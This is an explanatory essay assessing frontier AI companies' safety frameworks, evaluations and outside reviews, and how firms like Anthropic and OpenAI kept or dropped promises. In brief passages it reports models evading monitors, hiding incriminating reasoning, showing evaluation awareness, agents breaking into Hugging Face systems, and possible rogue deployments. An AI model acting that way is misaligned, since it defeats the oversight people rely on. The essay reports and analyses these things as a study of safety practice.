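# Frontier AI safety measures: whether they are adequate, what a stronger standard would require, and how it could spread

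## What frontier AI safety measures are and what "adequate" can mean

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, answer questions about biology and operate a web browser. Laws often identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them. A small number of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Frontier AI safety measures are the steps these companies take to keep their models from causing severe harm. Many describe these steps in a safety framework, a published policy on how the company identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its models.

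The measures mainly address three risks. The first is misuse for biological or chemical weapons, where a model supplies the expertise that a would-be attacker lacks. The second is cyberattack, where a model finds flaws in software and uses them to break into systems, either for a criminal or on its own initiative. The third is loss of human control, where a model acts against its developer's intentions and people either fail to notice or cannot stop it. Companies treat this third risk less uniformly than the others. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most covered weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. Only some covered models that copy themselves across servers or deceive their developers.

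### One model from training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published accounts of its safety work at several stages, so Astra is a convenient example.

Testing starts while a model is still in development. A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, to help people judge its risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, covers dozens of these evaluations. In one, ExploitBench, the model must turn each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser into an attack. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that memory had helped, because on one task Astra failed to exploit the given flaw and broke in using a different one it recalled from its training. The company therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still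 far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported. Test results can also mislead because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. A model that has it may behave differently in the test than it would elsewhere.

Test results help show whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. A model counts as Critical for cyberattack if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on such targets from a broad instruction. No single score determines whether a model meets this definition. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help it choose provisional pass marks for three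 new biology tests, and conceded that the choice was difficult. Astra scored below all three marks.

Frameworks tie thresholds to responses through if-then commitments, which specify what the developer will do if a model reaches a given level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Its rules require safeguards at that level even during development, so it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI was also cautious because AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks.

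The next measure is securing the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, including by training away its refusals. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra and tightened access to them. Anthropic's history of its framework (2026) lists similar plans from 2024: requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, making permissions expire, and using fake weights as bait for intruders.

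A developer's own staff usually work with a model before the public does. This internal use carries its own risks, because the model may have wide access to company systems and few outsiders know it exists. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions, before staff could use it widely. It also ran monitors that checked the model's written reasoning and actions and could call in a person to stop the work. Some models never get past internal use. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model that was more capable than any it offered at the time and that it had no plans to release, SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

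Safeguards are measures that lower the chance that a model causes harm. Developers combine them in layers so that one may catch what another misses, an approach called defence in depth. Astra's layers included training to refuse dangerous requests, separate classifiers that screen conversations, and tighter limits for accounts that looked risky. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports how often the model itself refused requests for forbidden cyber help on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers would have had to catch the rest, about one in twelve.

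Then somebody has to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which capabilities. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and released Astra broadly, but at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In April 2026, Anthropic had shared Claude Mythos Preview only with selected partners for defensive security work. Two months later, it offered a single model in two versions: Fable 5 for general use, with high-risk biology and cyber tasks blocked, and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, with those blocks lifted.

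Monitoring continues after release. OpenAI checks all outside use in which Astra operates software tools and can halt a task that looks unauthorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating plans there. Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to.

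### From voluntary policies to law

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) followed that December. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework stating which severe risks it would consider intolerable and, in the UK government's words, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below its thresholds. By December 2025 METR had counted twelve published frameworks. All twelve described safeguards for released models, nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI calls the frameworks a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. In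 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published an additional framework explaining how its practices correspond to the Californian and European requirements.

### Four tests of adequacy

People who argue over whether these measures are adequate often judge them by different criteria. Four criteria are common, and a developer can do well on one and badly on another.

The **promise test** asks whether a developer does what it said it would do. It is the least demanding of the four tests because the company writes the promises. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own framework, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the added risk minimal and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. That change may well have been sensible, but a company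 that can rewrite a rule after missing it will seldom fail this test for long. Anthropic disclosed a more troubling lapse in August 2026. For eleven months, its filters against biological-weapons help had not run on conversations with its contractors, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In both cases the public learned of the problem from the company. Other fields usually address this with third-party audits, which here would mean independent checks of a developer's safety claims or of its compliance with its own rules. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, found no standardised audits of this kind for safety frameworks.

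The **peer test** compares a developer with the best of its competitors. It is useful against the excuse that a measure is impossible, because if one company can encrypt its weights or publish its test results, others can too. It also exposes large gaps between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked Anthropic first overall and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. But a ranking is only relative, so the company at the top may still be unsafe.

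The **industry test** compares AI safety measures with those in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, which have long managed the risk of rare and terrible accidents. Operators in these fields work to explicit numerical limits on risk. They may also have to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. Bengio and colleagues report that AI frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical risk limits and do not yet fully match international standards for risk management, although some mention safety cases. Microsoft's framework defends qualitative thresholds on the ground that they allow flexibility while the understanding of AI risk is still young. This argument has some merit, because aviation has a long record of crashes from which to estimate probabilities and AI has no comparable record of catastrophes.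 But not knowing the probabilities is also a reason for wider safety margins.

The **risk-limit test**, which matters most to people outside the industry, is whether residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, stays below a level that society accepts. Specialists call the highest acceptable level the risk tolerance. Stating it fully requires both a probability and a severity, such as a maximum yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand people. Nobody can fully apply the test at present because no such limit has general agreement, and in practice each company sets the tolerance for everybody. According to the UK government, 27 nations agreed at the end of the Seoul summit to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks. Yet almost two years later, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that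 a risk is acceptable.

A company can pass the promise test and still fail the risk-limit test. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said that it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's model creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and that a similar OpenAI model would raise the total to 1.1%. OpenAI could release it without breaking a promise. The release might even look modest in terms of marginal risk, which counts only what a new model adds to the existing danger. But if society's limit were one in ten thousand a year, the added 0.1 percentage points alone would be ten times the limit. Anthropic's late evaluations are the reverse case, because they broke a promise but probably endangered no one.

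### Whether present measures suffice for present models

The case that they do is stronger than critics sometimes allow. Companies have acted on their thresholds even when this put them at some disadvantage. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Outside reviewers have also agreed with some of the companies' reassuring conclusions. METR (2026) examined and accepted Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Models have also had weaknesses that limit the damage they could do. METR placed a tester inside Anthropic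 to look for ways AI agents might evade their controls. He found several, including monitors that were trivial to fool, but according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) he also found the models "comically bad" at key parts of the process.

Those who think the measures fall short can point to the same reviews. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but called the evidence in the company's report inadequate to establish it. METR relied instead on later tests and on the absence of any public report that the model had automated a field of research. *Progress Report* (2026) summarises METR's study of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR concluded that AI agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. In a later system card, Anthropic raised its own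 estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Competition is another concern, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, and many of the people a model could harm are not customers of either.

Much of the disagreement is about whether safeguards or the models' limited abilities have kept people safe so far. If a model cannot build a weapon or run a serious attack, its safeguards are barely tested, so a clean record is weak evidence of their quality. The reassuring verdict on Opus 4.6 rested largely on the model not being capable enough to be dangerous in that way. Such verdicts soon go out of date when abilities grow from month to month, and Anthropic had already warned in February 2026 that ruling out its threshold for automated research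 took judgements "more subjective than we would like". For cyberattack, OpenAI can no longer argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous, because Astra is at the highest level on the company's scale. The case for releasing it therefore rests on its safeguards, which OpenAI itself judged to be sufficient.

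## Reviews of company safety frameworks

Developers decide for themselves whether their safeguards are good enough, and their safety frameworks are the main public account of how they decide. Two non-profits have graded these frameworks in detail. SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management, scored the text of twelve frameworks against a checklist. The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had a panel of experts grade nine companies on their frameworks and other safety practices. Both gave the industry low marks and put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top.

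### SaferAI's checklist

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria. The study adapted these criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, so it is a detailed version of the industry test.

The criteria have four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that a model is nearing that limit. Risk treatment covers security, safeguards and monitoring. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks that staff follow the rules.

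Each score runs from 0%, when the framework does not mention the matter, to 100%, when it meets the highest standard. On how often a company tests its models, Anthropic scored 100% because it specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger new tests. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. OpenAI scored 0%. Firm promises such as "we will" earned more than hedged ones such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. The team published its reasons for every score and the weight of each criterion, so readers who disagree can recalculate the totals.

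| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
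| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

Overall scores range from 8% to 34%, and no company reaches 50% in any dimension. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third, but the study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so that result may call for some caution.

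The scores mostly measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold even if it set the threshold so high that its tests would miss a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. But the typical framework earns 18% when scorers take its promises at face value, so judging the quality of those promises would be more likely to lower the score than to raise it.

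A more serious objection is that a framework may not reflect what a company does. Some companies may do more than they promise. OpenAI ran dozens of evaluations on GPT-6 Astra, although its framework scored nothing for testing frequency. Others may do less. xAI committed to sharing its evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Tests of the models themselves give a rough check. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) what an attacker would have to spend to make four models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. SaferAI had given xAI 19% for its safeguards against misuse,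 which fits this result and suggests that a weak framework may be a warning sign. But it had given Google DeepMind 40%, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI, so a stronger framework does not guarantee stronger safeguards.

### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural when AI companies are compared with nuclear operators, because AI is a young industry. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best commitment that any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion. This score, which they call the peer ceiling, allows a company to be compared with its peers instead of with another industry, because every commitment it counts already appears in some company's framework.

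An invented example with three companies and three criteria shows the calculation. The weights say how much each criterion counts towards the total.

| Criterion (weight) | Company A | Company B | Company C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a risk tolerance (50%) | 10% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Describes its security (25%) | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Commits to outside audits (25%) | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
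| Weighted total | 30% | 30% | 15% | 60% |

Company A's total is half of 10%, plus a quarter of 90%, plus a quarter of 10%, which makes 30%. The peer ceiling applies the same weights to the last column, so it is half of 50%, plus a quarter of 90%, plus a quarter of 50%, which makes 60%. No company here scores more than 30%, but one that combined A's security, B's risk tolerance and C's audits would score 60% using only existing practices.

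The peer ceiling for the twelve real companies is 54%, three times the median score and 20 points above Anthropic's. This may somewhat overestimate what a leading developer could promise now. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from a company outside the five that the study counts as leading in capability: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. A company with less capable models can make an ambitious promise more easily, because it may not have to act on it for years. The calculation also takes the highest of twelve scores that involve judgement, so any overly generous scores will tend to raise the ceiling. But these problems would have to be very large to account for the whole 20-point gap.

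The industry's youth may help explain its low scores in analysis and evaluation, but the low governance scores are hard to blame on it. The peer ceiling, which combines the best commitments from all twelve companies, exceeds the median by 55 percentage points in governance, 33 in treatment, 31 in identification and 22 in analysis and evaluation. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and an AI company could adopt both without any scientific advance. Google DeepMind scored 12% in governance even though it belongs to one of the world's largest companies. In analysis and evaluation, however, the peer ceiling is only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods needed may not exist yet.

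### Where the frameworks are weakest

**Unknown risks.** Companies generally list known dangers in their frameworks and test for those. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for committing to look for dangers not on the list, and the other three scored at most 10%. Missing methods cannot fully explain this, since OpenAI's first framework included a team effort to find new categories of risk. Meta scored 63% on looking for new risks after release, much higher than the rest. It promises to hold exercises with experts to imagine new threats and to design tests for any they find.

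**Risk tolerance.** Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Some describe the severity of the harm they want to avoid. xAI mentions more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, while OpenAI mentions death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But no company states the highest probability of such harm that it would tolerate.

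The frameworks are just as vague about safeguards. None sets a measurable target for protection against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether Astra passed or failed when it refused 91.5% of forbidden requests on a set of jailbreaks.

**Loss of control.** The median score for measures against this risk was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. Anthropic promised to develop an affirmative case that its models are safe but gave no plan for doing so. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches". Nobody knows how to solve this problem, and any company claiming to have solved it would deserve suspicion. But outsiders still need to know what a company will do if its models become dangerous before the research succeeds, and the frameworks contain few firm answers.

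**Independent oversight.** High-risk industries usually separate the people who assess a danger from those who profit by ignoring it. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive for AI risk in any detail, and seven companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. OpenAI scored 90% for having a Safety Advisory Group, a committee that reviews test results and recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without it. All twelve companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, so an evaluator may find a serious problem with no assurance that the public will hear of it.

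Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own learning than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account. Flexible wording helps a company adjust when its understanding changes, but also makes it hard for anyone else to show that the company has broken a promise.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader, and safety frameworks are only one of its six domains. The summer edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, including technical reports, research papers, benchmark results, news coverage and companies' answers to a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance then gave letter grades for the domains they knew best. They graded companies against fixed standards rather than against each other, and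 each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains.

| Company | Overall (score) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
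| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The existential safety grades concern plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The highest grade was D+, although the institute's summary puts the upper limit at C-. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leading companies, which scored higher than the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

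Reviewers judged Anthropic's safety framework the most detailed and gave it a B-. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had not published a framework, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. xAI has a framework but received only a D, because the reviewers saw nothing in it that linked crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

The index also covers testing, which SaferAI could not observe by reviewing documents. No company had tested the flagship models in the index with a human uplift trial, which compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. The company has since required Astra to pass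 its internal alignment evaluations before wide internal use, but this change came too late to count towards OpenAI's grade.

A change in letter grade can reflect a very small change in score. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, but its score fell only from 2.31 in the winter edition (2025) to 2.28. The scores of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also barely changed. Lower-ranked companies' scores changed more: Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32, while DeepSeek fell from 1.02 to 0.47 and xAI from 1.17 to 0.65. The two editions are not perfectly comparable, because the institute added two indicators and a reviewer for the summer edition.

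xAI's grades may have fallen partly because it did not answer the 2026 survey, the first time it had failed to do so since the index began. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. xAI's grades fell most in governance, where many survey questions are about whistleblowing, and in information sharing, where answering the survey is one of the indicators. But not answering does not explain the low grades in general, since Z.ai answered and scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud did not and scored 0.87. xAI's F for current harms was also unrelated to the survey, since reviewers cited reports that Grok had generated sexual images of children on a large scale.

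The Chinese companies may face another disadvantage. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) acknowledged that it judged companies on self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese firms rely more on state regulation. For 2026 the institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese rules. This should have reduced the problem, though reviewers still need evidence that a company does more than obey the law.

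Another concern is that the institute is not neutral. It chose the indicators and the reviewers, and one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Some reviewers also hold strong public views on the danger. In a statement for the web edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), David Krueger of the University of Montreal called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

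Existential safety is the domain most open to this objection. The overall score is a simple average of six domains, and without this one Anthropic would rise from C+ to B- and OpenAI from C to C+, while Google DeepMind would stay at C. The institute's interest in extreme risks therefore makes the leaders look somewhat worse, but it does not change their order, and none of them averages above a B- in the other five domains.

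### How far the two reviews agree

Five companies appear in both reviews and have published frameworks. SaferAI ranks them, from highest to lowest, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. The institute's panel, grading the same domain, gives the same order except that it puts Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. SaferAI's scores for those two differ by only one percentage point. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference from other rankings to their focus on explicit commitments. They say Meta describes its threat scenarios more concretely, while Google DeepMind uses more phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

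The absolute marks are much further apart. Anthropic's framework earned a B- from the panel but 34% from SaferAI, which would be an F on the usual American grading scale. SaferAI deliberately used an aspirational benchmark from industries with decades of practice, whereas the panel's reviewers could give credit as they saw fit. The two reviews also covered different documents. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic had moved to version 3 by the time the panel met. Neither mark can be converted into a probability of catastrophe, so neither review establishes whether a company passes the risk-limit test.

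Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development on its own in version 3 of its framework, and the methods treat this change very differently. In SaferAI's checklist, a policy on halting development carries about 3% of the total weight. Anthropic had scored 50% on it, so even a fall to zero would lower its overall score by only about 1.6 points. One of the institute's reviewers thought the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the panel's average grade for Anthropic's framework rose from C+ in the winter to B- in the summer. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers disagreed or valued other parts of the new version more. SaferAI's arithmetic is easier to inspect, but its fixed weights can make an important loss look trivial.

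A checklist that rewards firm wording can encourage companies to make promises they will not keep. In its assessment of the new version of Anthropic's framework, GovAI argued that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company would not follow in practice. A lower score therefore does not necessarily mean less safety, but this does not excuse vagueness about matters a company controls, such as who can overrule a release decision.

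The reviews are also not fully independent of each other, although they have different publishers. For the safety frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, but its own panel did the grading. Their agreement that companies lack numerical thresholds and independent oversight therefore comes partly from looking for the same things. Anyone can still check the underlying facts, such as the lack of numerical thresholds, by reading the frameworks.

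Both sets of marks are becoming outdated. According to the institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. Anthropic has also continued to revise its policy. According to the company's list of changes, version 3.2 gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, the power to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. A change like this should improve a governance score, but the SaferAI scores in the table above do not reflect it.

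Newer outside reviews have put more emphasis on how models behave. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that appeared in December and found large differences between leading models when they work as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did worst. This broadly fits the index, where DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral, all of which publish model weights, are in the lower half. But the index grades companies, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that it does not certify how safely any particular model performs, recommending it as a guide to how vendors govern themselves. A business choosing between two models would need both company grades and model tests.

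### The verdict of the International AI Safety Report

The second *International AI Safety Report* reaches a similar judgement without giving grades. Bengio and colleagues call the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management AI companies currently use, but describe their effectiveness as uncertain. They note that frameworks tend to cover a limited set of dangers and give less attention to others, such as unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent. The frameworks also differ in how often companies must test and how much margin they leave below a threshold. Some provide for deleting a dangerous model's weights, while others provide only for pausing its development.

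The report is not entirely independent of SaferAI's study either, since Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, the study's second author, led one of the report's chapters. But the report draws on a much wider group of experts, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed drafts.

The uncertainty comes mainly from a lack of evidence about how companies apply their frameworks. Most frameworks are recent, companies publish little about their practice, and outsiders have few ways to check it. Bengio and colleagues therefore conclude that a framework's effect depends on how fully the company carries it out. They cite a study that found AI companies had kept some of their earlier voluntary commitments much better than others.

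## The record of safety promises kept, changed and dropped

The study that Bengio and colleagues cite covers eight promises that AI companies made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first safety framework. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies have therefore had time to keep these promises.

### The White House commitments

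*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what all sixteen companies had done by the end of 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what it promised. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

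OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The average across all 16 companies was about 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did best on content provenance, marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them. The average was 92%, but half of the companies made no such models and had nothing to mark. The eight that did averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none got full marks. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies imply 17%.) Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for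 detecting threats from insiders.

The gap is probably partly due to how visible the two measures are. Customers can see a label on an image, and most companies that make image models had already joined a common labelling standard. Security is largely invisible, and companies have good reason to withhold details that could help thieves. A zero may therefore mean that a company kept quiet, not that it left its weights unprotected. But some openness is possible, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three security points. Secrecy is an even weaker excuse for the eight companies that scored zero on another commitment, to reward outsiders who report flaws, because a reward scheme is of little use if outsiders don't know about it.

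The study cannot show whether the promises changed the companies' behaviour. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. Some commitments were so vague that almost any effort counted. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms, as Wang and colleagues noted, prevents the detection of child exploitation.

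Safety frameworks are more specific, which makes it easier to see when a company changes its mind.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Each level had its own safety requirements. The central promise, as quoted by PC Gamer, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models advanced faster than its ability to meet those requirements. Version 2, in October 2024, kept what Anthropic called its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar promises. But many people got the impression that the company could not back out of its promises.

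Anthropic loosened several of the surrounding rules before it touched the pause itself. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists them:

- In October 2024, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help stopped being an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards and became a prompt for more testing.
- In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below.
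- In May 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

Anthropic gave reasons for each change, most of them sensible. For example, it argued that the main danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights hardly affected the risk. The timing is less reassuring, because Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard in the same month that it first applied it, with the release of Claude Opus 4. The promise it had dropped in March would have required it to have tests for ASL-4 ready by then.

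Some revisions weakened the policy, but others extended it. Version 2 added a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research, and the March 2025 update added one for models that could help state weapons programmes.

Anthropic dropped the pause promise in version 3, on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The difference is large for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong case that even teams backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing it. Its own plan is to complete "moonshot" research projects on security. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

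Anthropic blamed the change on "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, in a statement reported by Firstpost. It also described a collective action problem: if one developer paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected to need to, before a careless rival had forced it to choose.

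In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of the policy that it may also consider pausing in situations the policy does not list. The current wording, that the company "would strongly consider" pausing, is slightly stronger, but neither phrase is a commitment that outsiders could hold the company to.

### OpenAI's rule on halting development

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. OpenAI itself decides what those are, and in April 2025 it had not specified them. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out this gap and says the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

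In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. According to Fortune, testing whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy went from mandatory to voluntary.

OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 18 August 2026, eleven days after warning that Astra might be Critical, the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September and released it two days later. At the end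 of the month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify" how it should document the safety of its training runs.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads the rule. OpenAI paused only part of the work on Astra, which is less than halting development. But the rule covers models that have reached the Critical level, and in early August OpenAI had said only that Astra might have reached it. By the time OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it had also described the safeguards it thought such a model needed.

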